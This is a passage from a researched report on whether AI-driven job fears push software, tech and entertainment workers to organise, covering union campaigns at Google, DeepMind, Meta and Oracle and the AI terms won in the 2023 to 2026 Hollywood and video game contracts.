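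Wisconsin teachers show a similar pattern among real professionals. A 2011 law ended collective bargaining over their pay scales, letting school districts negotiate with individual teachers. Pay became more unequal only where several districts competed for teachers. Three years after the old contracts expired, union revenue per teacher had fallen by 73% in those areas and by 36% elsewhere. In competitive areas, membership was 6.8 points lower among the teachers whose pay had grown most and 3.5 points lower among the others. Teachers who gained most from individual bargaining were more likely to stop paying dues, though many others also left.

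The third test took place during the 2023 American screenwriters' strike. In August, about 100 days into the strike, Biasi and colleagues sent writers a report on how far individually negotiated pay exceeded the union minimums. They also asked whether most writers thought the union's demands met the needs of all members. Some writers, chosen at random, answered before seeing the report, and others answered afterwards. Of those who answered before seeing it, 9% reported a lack of solidarity, compared with 23% of those who answered afterwards. The report raised this share by 20.5 percentage points among writers with many screen credits, who could probably negotiate better pay for themselves, and by a statistically insignificant 5.5 points among those with few credits.

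The question was about what other writers thought, so the result does not show that successful writers themselves stopped supporting the strike. The strike continued for more than a month after the survey and ended with a contract that members ratified. The Writers Guild can also limit this conflict because it negotiates minimum rates and lets successful writers bargain for more. Biasi and colleagues examined a sample of American union contracts and found that 25% set only minimums and 69% set a full pay scale. A programmers' union that negotiated only minimum rates would give its highest earners less reason to object.

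Biasi and colleagues calculate that rising pay inequality accounts for only 5% to 7% of the decline in American union membership since 1980.

Pezold and colleagues found that workers became slightly more willing to vote for a union when they grew more confident of finding another job, although people with good job offers might be expected to avoid unions. Between May and September 2023, they asked more than 5,000 American private-sector workers how likely they would be to find a new job within three months of a layoff. They then showed a random group an estimate for similar workers, based on official data. Workers who came to believe that their chance was 10 percentage points higher became about one point more likely to say they would vote for a union and nearly two points more likely to look for another job.

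This is probably because a worker who can easily find another job has less to fear from employer retaliation. The effect on union support was more than twice as large among people who expected strong opposition from management. It was also larger among those who thought many colleagues supported a union. However, changing people's beliefs about their job prospects did not affect how much they would pay for a guide to unionising or the messages about unions they wrote for colleagues. Historical data for American states and counties showed no consistent link between a strong job market and union activity either.

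These results can both be right, because Biasi and colleagues studied how unequal workers' prospects are, while Pezold and colleagues studied how good those prospects are. If every engineer at a company could easily find another job, they could all take risks together more safely. If only the best ten could, those ten would have less reason to bargain alongside the rest.

Company shares can both help and hinder a union. Many technology companies pay part of a salary in shares that employees receive over several years, and an engineer who leaves early loses those she has not yet received. Leaving therefore costs her money, which should help a union keep her. But the shares also give her an interest in cheaper labour. Suppose she is due $150,000 in shares, and the price rises by 5% when the company replaces 200 support staff with AI. She gains $7,500 from their dismissal, though that may matter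 less to her if her own job is at risk.

Engineers on temporary visas may want a union but be afraid to support one. Someone who loses a job while on an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled employees, generally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change immigration status or leave the country. The law protects visa holders who support a union, but a complaint to the National Labor Relations Board can take far longer than 60 days. If fear of retaliation discourages workers with poor job prospects from supporting a union, as Pezold and colleagues' results suggest, it should discourage these engineers more than most.

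Professional identity can also be an obstacle to organising. During the campaign to unionise technology staff at *The New York Times*, the organiser Marybeth Seitz-Brown told KQED that the staff resembled the paper's journalists of the 1930s, who had often thought of themselves as professionals instead of workers. Those journalists organised anyway, so the obstacle is not permanent. Some objections concern how unions operate. The worker who spoke to LeadDev thought that unions could add bureaucracy and slow decisions in some companies. Sceptics in Blind's 2024 survey called unions "not meritocratic" and said they "hold back earnings of top performers", according to a news report quoted in a forum thread by chobeat.

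Other workers seem about as likely as professionals to care about their work for its own sake. Jacobs found that a third of workers in the four countries were motivated mainly by purpose, learning or contribution to society, and that these motives were spread evenly across white-collar and blue-collar jobs. Professionals may differ in believing that individual talent determines what happens to them, a belief that is easier to hold while the job market rewards talent.

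### What changes if AI replaces skilled workers

Earlier waves of technology often made skilled workers more valuable, which gave them a reason to bargain alone. Golin and Rauh cite research by the political scientist Carlos Felipe Balcázar, who found that unionisation among skilled American workers declined between 2004 and 2014. He attributes this to robots that complemented their skills, so that they gave up more by spending time and effort on a union. AI could have the opposite effect if it does the skilled work itself.

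In Biasi and colleagues' model, if AI lowered the rival's offer to the senior engineer from $250,000 to $205,000, she would no longer gain by leaving, because moving would cost her $40,000. A union could then keep her. She might not welcome a pay scale that favoured her colleagues, but she would have lost her best alternative to it. One commentator quoted by Tech Policy Press argues that the technology job market has already changed significantly, because of repeated layoffs and because AI companies' promises to automate programming help employers justify cutting staff.

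AI seems to have harmed junior workers' prospects more than senior workers' so far, judging by the payroll records that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen studied. A wider gap between junior and senior programmers would make them harder to organise together, even if the juniors became more interested in a union. Gallup found a sign of a broader decline, with technology workers making up 13% of laid-off Americans but only 6% of those employed, although these figures do not separate senior from junior staff.

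A general decline would also have mixed effects. Suppose AI convinces programmers that their risk of losing their job is 40 points higher than they thought, and that their chance of finding another within three months is 20 points lower. Golin and Rauh's linear estimate implies that the first belief would raise interest in a union by 2.6 points, and Pezold and colleagues' estimate implies that the second would reduce it by 2.1, for a net gain of half a point. This sum is only illustrative, because the surveys asked different questions and Golin and Rauh's participants may already have allowed for worse job prospects in their answers. But it shows how AI could both frighten programmers and make them more cautious about organising.

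Fear of automation should increase support for a union more where colleagues already support one, because organising then feels safer and more likely to succeed. Where nobody has started a campaign, learning to use AI may look like better protection, given Gallup's finding that layoffs in technology fell mostly on people who rarely used AI. A programmer who believes that using AI protected people from those layoffs can start learning it immediately, without asking colleagues to take a risk.

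## Organising among software and technology workers since 2019

Surveys and experiments record what people say they would do about a union, while the technology industry offers a test of their behaviour. Its staff use AI heavily, have been through several years of layoffs and had almost no unions to begin with. If fear of automation leads knowledge workers to organise, these workers should have formed unions, and the founders should give replacement by AI as a main reason. Several groups have organised since 2019, but most had other complaints, and very few have a contract.

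### From protest to union drives

In *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push*, Bansal (2026) reports that Emily Mazo, who studies collective action in technology at Columbia University, divides the recent history into periods. From roughly 2014 to 2019, technology workers mostly protested about social issues such as immigration policy, government contracts and discrimination. From 2019 to 2022 they turned to their own working conditions, sharing salary figures, demanding the reinstatement of dismissed colleagues and forming unions. The current period began with the layoffs of late 2022.

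The best-known success of the first period was the campaign against Project Maven, a $9 million contract to build computer vision for American military drones. About 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against it in 2018, according to *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022). Nine engineers also refused to build a security system that Google needed to compete for secure government work. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. The nine had leverage without a union because Google did not want to alienate such influential engineers.

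Mazo told Bansal that employers had mostly ignored other protesters or retaliated against them, which convinced the protesters that they and their bosses had different goals. Collective Action in Tech, a project that documents these disputes, counted 12 unions that office workers formed in 2021, though the total number of protests it recorded fell. One of its researchers suggested in MIT Technology Review's *Why the balance of power in tech is shifting toward workers* (2022) that people had realised how hard it was to achieve change alone.

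*The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mazo, the organiser JS Tan and a colleague also found that taking part in social activism strongly predicted labour organising. Politics still brings people into organising. Joshua Carroll, a product manager at Google, told KQED that he kept politics out of the office until the war in Gaza in 2023. He then joined the Tech Workers Coalition because he objected to the use of Google's technology in Gaza.

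Tan and Clarissa Redwine, who have both spent years trying to unionise the industry, discuss the current period in Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026). Redwine thinks organising reached perhaps its lowest point in 2024 and early 2025, and that new efforts are "based mostly on issues of AI". Organising did not pick up in the two years after the layoffs began, which suggests that fear of losing a job is not enough to start a union. Redwine says technology staff no longer need convincing that they are workers, but must decide whether to risk organising when other jobs are hard to find.

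"Issues of AI" also covers much more than workers being replaced. An engineer may object to selling AI to armies, to software that records her keystrokes, or to being told to use a tool she doesn't trust, without expecting to lose her job to AI.

### How researchers record these disputes

Much of this history relies on the archive of Collective Action in Tech, which Mazo, Tan, Redwine and several other organisers maintain. They describe their aim as "building a counter-power" against the technology industry, so they are not neutral observers, though they are open about their method.

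*Collective Action in Tech*, an archive by Tan and Nedzhvetskaya (2020), lists 506 actions up to March 2023. It leaves out games and digital media but includes everyone who works for an information technology company, so it covers Amazon warehouse staff and food couriers as well as programmers. It also includes about 600 Google employees who opposed a COVID-19 vaccine mandate. Boag and colleagues explain that the archive's founders searched a news database for articles about the computing industry in which a word such as "employee" or "contract" appeared within about 25 words of one such as "petition", "strike" or "union". The public had contributed about 5% of the entries by 2021.

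Collective Action in Tech's archive will probably include a petition at Google that English-language reporters write about, but it will miss a team at a payroll software company that quietly collects 20 union cards and then gives up. It therefore lacks many of the failures that would help to show whether frightened workers organise. When its count rose from 114 actions in 2019 to 119 in 2020, Collective Action in Tech warned that public reports might not reflect the real growth rate.

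The archive is more useful for studying what people demanded. Boag and colleagues found that 49.8% of entries about white-collar workers had an "ethics" label, compared with 8.6% of those about blue-collar workers. News coverage could exaggerate even this difference, since a programmer who objects to a weapons contract is more newsworthy than one who wants more severance pay. It could also make the link between social protest and later union drives look stronger than it is, if reporters watch a company more closely after its first protest.

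### How far each group has got

Journalists sometimes report that workers have "unionised" when the workers have only signed a petition or held a vote among existing union members. Neither amounts to union recognition, which itself does not guarantee a contract.

| Group | Furthest step | Main complaint | Was fear of replacement by AI a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCL, Pittsburgh | First contract, 2021 | Pay and benefits | No |
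| New York Times Tech Guild | First contract, 2024 | Pay and job protection | No |
| University of California | Application to add 2,100 staff to a unit with a contract, May 2026 | Workload and insecurity | Yes, among others |
| Alphabet Workers Union | Petition with 4,500 signatures, July 2026 | Terms of layoffs | Partly |
| Google DeepMind, London | Application for compulsory recognition, November 2026 | Military use of AI | No |
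| Meta | Petition with 1,600 signatures and a British sign-up campaign, June 2026 | Tracking | Partly |
| Oracle | Letter from 600 laid-off workers, April 2026 | Severance | They had already lost their jobs |

Only HCL's staff and the Tech Guild have won a first contract, and both groups voted for a union before ChatGPT came out. None of the seven groups provides the strongest support for the claim, which would be a case where non-union staff at a private company organised mainly because they feared replacement by AI and then won a contract.

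HCL's staff in Pittsburgh worked on Google products as contractors, for less pay and poorer benefits than Google's employees. In September 2019 they voted 49 to 24 to join the United Steelworkers, forming what Bansal calls the first recognised majority union of software engineers in the United States. They ratified a contract almost two years later, in 2021. In the meantime, the National Labor Relations Board's lawyers accused HCL of moving some of their work to Poland, so any threat to their jobs came from other programmers rather than AI.

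The Tech Guild, whose members build and run *The New York Times*' website and apps, won its union election in March 2022 by 404 votes to 88 and now has more than 700 members. In November 2024 it struck for a week that included the presidential election, when the paper most needed its website. Jacobin's interviewer, Eric Blanc, calls the strike well organised but says it failed to disrupt operations. Unlike a factory, a well-built website can run for days without its workers. The strike may still have helped, since the Guild reached a first contract the following month. The Guild later complained about AI monitoring, long after its members had organised for other reasons.

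### The University of California

The campaign at the University of California comes closest to supporting the claim. On 21 May 2026 an existing union, University Professional and Technical Employees, asked a state labour board to recognise a larger bargaining unit for IT staff. Belasco (2026) writes in *We Just Formed the Largest Tech Union in America* that the expansion added 2,100 people, for a total of 8,400. Belasco is an analyst at the university's Los Angeles campus and a local officer of the union.

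In the organisers' survey, 65% of respondents said the university had asked them to take on more work because of staff shortages, and only 22% felt secure in their positions. They worried that AI would fill the vacancies. Dissatisfied people are more likely to answer a union's survey, and these answers are as much about heavier workloads as about job loss. But replacement was one of the stated reasons for organising, and staff connected it to managers' decisions about whether to hire.

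The new members also had advantages that most programmers lack. About 6,300 people were already in the unit, and Belasco says their contract protects them against unilateral layoffs and lets the union bargain over the use of AI. In February 2025 the union's members were preparing for a strike vote, according to Jacobin's *Unions Can Save Tech Workers and Tech Work* (2026). The university is a public employer, and unions are much more common in the public sector. A programmer at a private company might be just as frightened but would have to start a union and negotiate its first contract. The enlarged unit still needed the board's recognition when Belasco announced it as a victory.

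### Two campaigns at Google

The Alphabet Workers Union remains a minority union among Google's own employees, but Tan and Nedzhvetskaya record that ten Google Fiber contractors became its first official bargaining unit in 2022. Fortune (2023) reports that YouTube Music contractors in Texas voted 41 to 0 to unionise. The YouTube Music team lost its jobs in early 2024 without getting a contract.

Among Google's own staff, the union has concentrated on job security. Its petition started in January 2025 with about 400 signatures, according to The Next Web's *Google workers rally at Mountain View HQ*, and had 4,500 by July 2026. That is between 2% and 3% of Alphabet's workforce. The petition has four demands:

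- guaranteed severance, at least as generous as the packages Google paid in January 2023
- voluntary exit packages before any compulsory layoffs
- an end to performance ratings that force managers to grade staff against a fixed curve
- the option for workers on visas to take severance as paid leave, which would give them longer to find a new sponsor

Dan Freedman, a Google engineer and union member, told Bansal that staff were under pressure to do more work and to use AI tools that did not work well. Yet none of the four demands limits what Google may do with AI. That may be sensible, because an employee with guaranteed severance doesn't need to prove that AI caused the layoff.

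Alphabet Workers Union's *Googlers for Job Security* presents voluntary exit packages as a campaign success and says Google has offered them to more than 70,000 employees. The campaign may have influenced Google, but companies also have their own reasons to prefer volunteers, who are less likely to sue or upset remaining colleagues. The union has not won a right to the packages, and KQED reports that the petition still asked Google to make them an established policy.

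Google DeepMind's London staff have made more formal progress, though job loss is not their main concern. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reports that they want to end the use of their technology by Israel and the US military. In May 2026, 98% of voting members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind backed a request for recognition. Only union members could vote, so the result is weak evidence of support among the rest of the roughly 1,000 staff the union wanted to represent. DeepMind told Fortune (2026) that there had been "no vote to unionize".

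Google refused voluntary recognition on 20 May but offered talks through Acas, the state-backed conciliation service, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). The Communication Workers Union called the offer "an historic first" in *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). The talks did not lead to recognition. On 12 November the Communication Workers Union and Unite, another union, applied to the Central Arbitration Committee for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays reporting by WIRED. A union official said management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while Google said it had acted in good faith.

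As of 1 December, Steinhorn (2026) expected a vote soon among 1,200 employees, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*. Organisers told Steinhorn they wanted a right to refuse work on ethical grounds, such as work on technology that lets armies automate killing. Winning the ballot would not guarantee this right. The committee can require Google to negotiate over pay, hours and holidays, but Google could still refuse to discuss weapons.

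Pezold and colleagues' results suggest that AI researchers who could easily get jobs at rival laboratories can organise at less risk than most. Some of the people best placed to organise may therefore have the least reason to fear replacement.

A recent change in British law may help unions reach more of Google's staff. Stan (2026) reports in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* that Google will let another union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices because unions now have a right to enter workplaces. Prospect would still have to sign up employees and win recognition.

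### Meta and Oracle

Meta employees organised against the Model Capability Initiative, a programme that records their mouse movements and keystrokes to train AI models. On 12 May 2026 staff in at least five American offices posted flyers against it, and by mid-June more than 1,600 people had signed a petition. Meta had also moved thousands of employees to AI teams, where some said they were labelling data for its models. It then laid off about 10% of its workforce in May, more than 8,000 people according to Belasco.

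Fear of replacement is part of this complaint, since a model that learns from an engineer's keystrokes might later do some of her work. But an organiser at Meta in London told Bansal that colleagues had previously accepted the risk of a layoff as a fair exchange for high pay. They became ready to organise after Meta introduced "invasive monitoring", gave them work on models they considered questionable and, in their view, treated them with disrespect. If this organiser is right, the risk of losing their jobs did not by itself make Meta's staff want a union, and they started to organise when, in Kelly's terms, their treatment seemed unjust.

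In June Meta agreed to let employees pause the data collection for up to 30 minutes at a time. Employees seem to have won this small concession with a petition and without union recognition. Meanwhile, the London organiser was recruiting colleagues to United Tech and Allied Workers (UTAW), the technology branch of the Communication Workers Union, and after a few weeks spoke of going "from hundreds to thousands" of sign-ups. Union membership on that scale could support a request for recognition.

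Former Oracle employees make the most direct accusation of replacement, saying the company used them to train AI systems and then dismissed them. In April more than 600 signed a letter asking for higher severance and longer healthcare coverage. Oracle replied that it would accept only individual letters, so they sent those too and got nothing. One organiser said an anonymous personnel officer answered requests through a ticketing system and gave no explanation.

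The letter came too late to save the workers' jobs. They had lost their leverage because they could not withhold work from a company that no longer employed them, and they had no union contract to enforce. Many of them lived in different countries and met only through an online chat group set up with Kaitlin Cort, the founder of What We Will, an organisation for technology workers affected by AI. Cort told Bansal that most people now approaching the group want to unionise, which was not true before. People who contact such a group are hardly typical, but their interest suggests that some workers respond to AI by looking for a union.

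### Ireland and India

In Ireland, where several American technology companies have their European headquarters, workers have a constitutional right to join a union, but the law has traditionally let employers decide whether to recognise it. In May 2021 Isabella Plunkett, who reviewed Facebook posts for the contractor Covalen in Dublin, spoke to a parliamentary committee with the support of the Irish Communications Workers' Union. Moderators' decisions could help to train automated filters, but Plunkett's main complaints were about harm from the work itself, psychological support and the secrecy that the job imposed.

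In India, Tata Consultancy Services, the country's largest IT services company, announced in July 2025 that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or 2% of its workforce. Its chief executive attributed the cuts to a skills mismatch, not to productivity gains from AI. The Karnataka State IT/ITeS Employees Union protested and complained to the state's labour department. Fear of job loss mattered there, but the union could fight the cuts as a breach of labour law without showing that AI was responsible.

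Sum and colleagues describe a clearer case of displacement in India. They interviewed an American data analyst who had moved from complex analysis to labelling data for a system meant to automate that analysis. The analyst later learned that hundreds of people doing similar labelling in India had lost their jobs because the AI no longer needed as much training. The analyst felt disposable and found it hard "to feel motivated to do work that makes yourself obsolete". That describes discouragement at least as much as a desire to organise. American labour law would also have prevented the analyst and the Indian workers from forming one bargaining unit.

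### Layoffs blamed on AI

Companies mean different things when they connect layoffs with AI. People Matters, a website for personnel managers, reports that Jack Dorsey, chief executive of the payments company Block, cited efficiency gains from AI when it cut roughly 4,000 jobs, in effect claiming that AI had displaced workers. Microsoft planned to eliminate about 4,800 jobs while increasing its investment in AI, but it may only have wanted to spend the money elsewhere. Oracle, after cutting around 21,000 jobs in a year, disclosed that wider use of AI could continue to reduce its workforce.

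Executives have a reason to exaggerate the role of AI in layoffs, because investors may prefer a company that automates to one that hired too many people. Tan attributes the change in the industry after 2022 to higher interest rates and managers who wanted to suppress employee protests. These explanations apply to layoffs that began before AI could do much of a programmer's work, but they don't rule out AI as a factor.

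When employers have attributed job cuts to AI, UTAW has sometimes replied that the jobs moved abroad. In August 2025 TikTok put several hundred British content moderation jobs at risk and pointed to its growing use of AI. It also said that some of the work would move to other European offices and outside contractors, which partly supports the union's reply. Companies made similar moves before AI was a plausible explanation. In 2023 a team trainer on a Google contract at the consultancy Accenture told Fortune that the contract's American staff would shrink from about 130 to 40, and that the American workers had to train their replacements in the Philippines and India.

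Suppose a company dismisses 100 support staff in London and says AI has replaced them. If it has hired 90 people in Manila, the jobs have mostly moved. If it has hired nobody and a chatbot answers the customers, AI has displaced the staff. If it has hired 40 people in Manila because the chatbot halves the work and helps less experienced people do the rest, both explanations are partly right. Outsiders would need staffing figures for each team and country to tell these cases apart, and companies rarely publish them.

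The cause of the 100 job losses matters because a contract that restricts AI would not help if the work went to Manila, and a limit on outsourcing would not help if a chatbot took over. Unionised American employers may have a legal reason to blame AI, because *Fibreboard* can oblige them to bargain over contracting out but may not cover the purchase of AI. The union has an incentive to blame outsourcing instead, so neither side's account is reliable without supporting figures.

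### Layoffs as a reason to organise and as an obstacle

Sum and colleagues interviewed 44 organisers from 28 American workplaces, including engineers, customer support staff and logistics workers. Their reasons for organising included low pay, discrimination, unethical projects and unfair dismissals. Layoffs also led many to seek better protection and severance. But one organiser said that after a second round of layoffs "people were worried that their name would be added to the next list". Some engineers had been unemployed for more than a year.

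The study included only organisers, so it cannot show how many frightened workers did nothing. Three of its four authors had been heavily involved in union campaigns, and they left out some findings that employers might use against unions. The interviews still help explain how the same threat can both build a union and destroy it.

The dismissal of a popular colleague who had criticised management led staff at one company to form a union. When mass layoffs followed, the union negotiated better severance. The company then hired support workers in the Philippines to fill some of the gaps, and one organiser also worried about AI. Later the company offered every remaining employee a buyout. Most accepted, including the remaining organisers, and the union dissolved. Many who left struggled to find work that paid as well.

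Voluntary exit packages like those the Alphabet Workers Union wants at Google could have a similar effect. They are better for employees than compulsory layoffs, and a frightened engineer may reasonably take one. But when an organiser accepts a package, the union has one fewer person to recruit other employees.

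## Strikes and agreements over AI in film, television and video games

Hollywood's writers and actors already had unions when they began bargaining over AI. In 2023 both groups went on strike, partly over AI, and won contracts that limit how studios may use it. Video game performers struck for almost eleven months in 2024 and 2025, mainly over AI. In 2026 the writers and actors renegotiated without striking and got less on AI than they had asked for.

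### Why these workers could strike

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) and SAG-AFTRA each negotiate with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents the major studios and streaming services. The alliance signs on behalf of many companies, and the broadcast networks sign alongside it (WGA, 2026). A studio that accepts a limit on AI therefore knows that its main rivals have accepted the same limit, whereas a software company negotiating alone with its programmers would have no such assurance.

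Membership is high even though writers and actors move from one short job to the next. The major studios hire under the union contracts, and a writer who changes studio stays in the same union and health plan. According to the WGA, a writer had to earn $46,759 a year from work under the contract to qualify for that plan in 2025–26, which gives writers a strong reason to take union jobs.

A strike also stops production. A nightly comedy show needs a new script every day, and nobody can film a drama without its cast. When the technology staff of *The New York Times* struck in 2024, the website kept running, but the writers' strike "partially brought the industry to a standstill", according to Fortune (2026). Studios could still release finished films and buy foreign series, and they saved money on halted productions, which helps explain why they held out for months.

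The two unions' disputes are good evidence of what organised workers can win on AI. But both unions have their roots in the 1930s, so the disputes can't show that AI makes unorganised workers want a union.

### The writers' strike of 2023

On 1 May 2023, as its contract with the studios expired, the Writers Guild of America (WGA) drew up a chart of its proposals and the studios' replies. The guild had proposed to ban using AI to write or rewrite scripts, using AI output as source material, and training AI on members' scripts (WGA, 2023). The studios rejected the proposal and offered annual meetings to discuss advances in technology. The writers' strike began on 2 May (Akin Gump, *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA*).

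AI was one of many disputes. The guild estimated that its proposals would bring writers $429 million a year and that the studios' offer would bring them $86 million. The studios had also refused to discuss a minimum number of writers for each series. But the AI proposal would have cost the studios very little in 2023, when they were hardly using AI to write scripts. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, the talks over AI deadlocked because studios have always been reluctant to write rules for a technology before they have an established use for it.

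Fortune (2023) reported that in August the studios offered not to treat AI-written scripts as "literary material", the contract's term for writing that earns pay and credit. Under the offer, writers would also lose no pay if AI had contributed to a script. The guild still thought the studios wanted it "to cave". The two sides reached a deal on 24 September, and DLA Piper (2023) reports that writers could return to work on 27 September, after a 148-day strike.

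WGA East's *Summary of the 2023 WGA MBA* sets out the final terms, which are easiest to judge beside the guild's first proposal:

| Subject | Guild's proposal, May 2023 | Contract, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing scripts | AI may not write or rewrite them | AI output is not literary material, so AI cannot count as a writer |
| Source material | AI output may not serve as source material | Same as the proposal |
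| Training | Companies may not train AI on members' scripts | No ban, but the guild may argue that the contract or the law forbids it |
| Compulsory use | Not listed | A company may not require a writer to use AI; a writer may choose to, with the company's consent |
| Disclosure | Not listed | A company must tell a writer if material it provides contains AI output |

The rule on source material protects writers' income as well as their credit. Until the 2026 contract, the writer of an hour-long Netflix episode adapted from source material received $23,216 in first-year residuals, which are payments for the reuse of a writer's work. That was about two-thirds of the payment for an original episode, according to WGA East's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ*. If a chatbot's outline had counted as source material, a studio could have generated one and cut the writer's residuals by about a third.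 It could also have asked a chatbot for a bad first draft and hired a writer to fix it at the lower rate for a rewrite. The 2023 contract rules this out, according to the guild's magazine, *Written By*.

The guild did not get its ban on training. Authors Guild's *WGA Agreement Introduces Key Protections for TV and Film Writers Against AI* quotes the compromise, in which each side was "reserving all rights" because the law was unsettled. The studios gave up some things they might have wanted to do later, such as crediting a machine, but could still argue that they were allowed to sell scripts as training data. They also had to meet the guild about AI at least twice a year, slightly more than they had offered before the strike.

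### What the actors won in 2023, and why some voted no

SAG-AFTRA's members walked out on 14 July 2023, while the writers were still on strike. Negotiations resumed on 2 October, collapsed on 11 October and started again on 24 October (*Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections*, 2023). The union wanted each project that used a performer's likeness to require the performer's informed consent, with separate negotiations for any further project. It reached a deal on 8 November, after 118 days on strike.

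The contract set different rules for two kinds of digital replica. If a studio makes a replica of an actor it has hired for a film, it must get her consent to a reasonably specific description of how it will use the replica, and pay her for the days it estimates she would otherwise have worked. If she films for six days and her replica appears in scenes that would have taken her another four, she should receive ten days' pay. If the studio uses a replica it did not make, such as one she already owns, it also needs her consent, but the 2023 contract let it negotiate any price.

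The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), which compares the old rules with the new, shows two large exceptions to the consent requirement. A studio could digitally alter a performance as long as the result matched what was, in the contract's words, "scripted, performed and/or recorded", and could use the actor's replica to dub the film into another language.

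A synthetic performer is an AI-generated character that looks like a real person but is not recognisable as anyone in particular, so there is nobody to ask for consent. The 2023 contract required a studio to notify the union and bargain if it wanted to use one in a role for which it had hired no human. The contract set no minimum payment and did not ban the practice.

Some members thought these terms too weak. Justine Bateman, a film-maker and former actor who had advised the union's negotiators on AI, urged members to reject the contract because it allowed synthetic performers at all. Others objected that consent meant little if a studio could make it a condition of the job. A star can refuse to be scanned and keep the part, but an unknown actor who refuses may lose it to someone who agrees. A union contract can address this only by banning scans or making them expensive.

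In December, members approved the contract with 78.33% of the vote on a turnout of 38.15%, according to SAG-AFTRA (2023), so about 30% of eligible members voted for it. The writers had approved their own contract almost unanimously, though pay and other terms also affected both votes.

### The video game strike of 2024 and 2025

SAG-AFTRA has a separate contract with video game companies. On 26 July 2024, after more than a year and a half of talks, the union called a strike against a group of large companies including Activision and Electronic Arts. The strike was much more clearly about AI than the Hollywood strikes had been, as the two sides had agreed on most other subjects.

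SAG-AFTRA and the employers could not agree on which performers the AI rules would protect, especially where several people contributed to one character, who might look and sound like none of them. SAG-AFTRA (2025) reported in March 2025 that the union had proposed using ordinary business records to establish whose work went into a character, and that the employers had rejected this. Studios presumably keep such records already, since they have to pay people for recording sessions. By the union's account, the employers also thought they could use publicly available recordings, such as a performer's YouTube videos, without applying the contract's protections. A company could then have copied an actor's voice from an interview even if she had refused to let it copy her voice from a recording session.

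The union suspended the strike on 11 June 2025 after reaching a deal, which members ratified in July with about 95% in favour. The contract requires companies to disclose their use of digital replicas and obtain consent, and lets performers suspend their consent to new material during a strike. Pay rose by about 15% immediately, with three further annual rises of 3%.

The video game strike lasted more than twice as long as either Hollywood strike, probably because it did less immediate damage. A large game takes years to make, and a studio can often postpone the voice recording while programmers and artists keep working. The union had also exempted many games already in production, and it let other companies hire its members if they signed interim agreements that included its AI terms. Those agreements kept some members in work and showed that some employers could accept the terms, but they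 also meant that the industry never stopped.

### Unions inside game studios

The performers' contract does not cover the artists, programmers, writers and testers whom game studios employ directly. These workers have had to organise one workplace at a time. In May 2022, quality-assurance testers at Raven Software, then an Activision studio, voted 19 to 3 for a union. In January 2023, about 300 testers at ZeniMax, a Microsoft-owned group of studios, won recognition through the Communications Workers of America. Most of the staff at Bethesda Game Studios, part of ZeniMax, followed in July 2024.

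AI did not start the ZeniMax campaign, since the testers began voting in early December 2022, days after the release of ChatGPT, and must have been organising before it came out. Recognition was also unusually easy for them to win, because Microsoft was seeking regulators' approval to buy Activision Blizzard and had promised to stay neutral if staff organised. In the United States, 82% of game workers told the Game Developers Conference that they supported unions, but most of them work for companies that have made no such promise.

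In December 2023 ZeniMax and the union agreed an AI clause, well before settling the rest of the contract. The company promised to use AI in ways that add to workers' abilities and do not harm them. It must also notify the union when introducing AI may affect members' work, and bargain if the union asks. The clause became part of the testers' first full contract, which they ratified in June 2025, two months after voting to authorise a strike.

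The clause is useful because it requires ZeniMax to bargain over decisions to introduce AI, which American law does not clearly require. Suppose ZeniMax wants software that can play through a level 10,000 times overnight and report the bugs. Without the clause, the union would first have to prove that the company was obliged to discuss the plan, and the testers could lose their jobs before the National Labor Relations Board resolved the dispute. The clause lets the union skip that step and ask for retraining or a limit on job cuts. It does not ban any use of AI, and ZeniMax can still refuse the union's requests, in which case the testers' leverage depends on how much the company needs them.

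### What the writers gained and dropped in 2026

Before the 2026 negotiations, the guild's leaders were fairly satisfied with the 2023 rules. The A.V. Club's *The WGA wants residuals for writers whose work is fed into AI* quotes John August, a co-chair of the negotiating committee, as saying that the protections had "held up" and that studios were not trying to replace writers with AI. The guild's main new demand was that writers receive a share of the income when a studio licensed their scripts to an AI company. August argued that writers should be paid for this as they are when a studio sells a series to another channel. He accepted that the studios own the copyright, so the writers were not claiming a right to refuse such deals.

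The Writers Guild of America and the studios reached a deal on 4 April after three weeks, but the writers did not get the share of AI licensing income they had demanded. TheWrap's *The WGA-AMPTP Deal Reflects a Major Shift in Hollywood’s Labor Talks* reports that the demand had stalled early. The studios cited the collapse of Disney's $1 billion deal with OpenAI to argue that they had no serious licensing income to share. The entertainment lawyer Jonathan Handel told TheWrap that studios would probably wait for the courts to settle whether AI companies need a licence at all.

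The new contract keeps the 2023 rules and adds a duty to inform the guild about some training licences. The guild can then ask for a meeting to discuss the licence, including "remuneration, if any". The text in the WGA memorandum is narrow. A studio has to give notice only if

- the other party is an outside company
- that company pays the studio
- the AI system is commercially available to the public
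- the purpose of the training is to create new outputs.

A studio that trained its own private model on 5,000 old scripts would owe no notice under this clause. The guild might still learn of the model at one of the twice-yearly meetings, which cover each company's use and intended use of generative AI. Learning about a licence, or meeting to discuss it, does not entitle a writer to payment.

Members approved the contract by 4,282 votes to 456, or 90.38%, on 24 April, according to a press release from WGA (2026). The guild's health fund was a more urgent concern for them than AI. TheWrap's *Writers Guild Releases Tentative Agreement With AMPTP* reports that the fund had lost $122 million from its reserves in two years. The deal should bring the fund $321 million over its term, including $280 million of new money from the companies. In return, the guild accepted a contract that lasts four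 years instead of the usual three and runs until 1 May 2030.

An extra contract year matters more for AI than for most subjects. Between May 2023 and April 2026, AI-generated video went from a curiosity to a technology for which Disney had planned a billion-dollar deal. The writers will be working under rules from 2026 whatever AI can do by 2029, and a union normally cannot strike while its contract is in force.

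### What the actors gained and dropped in 2026

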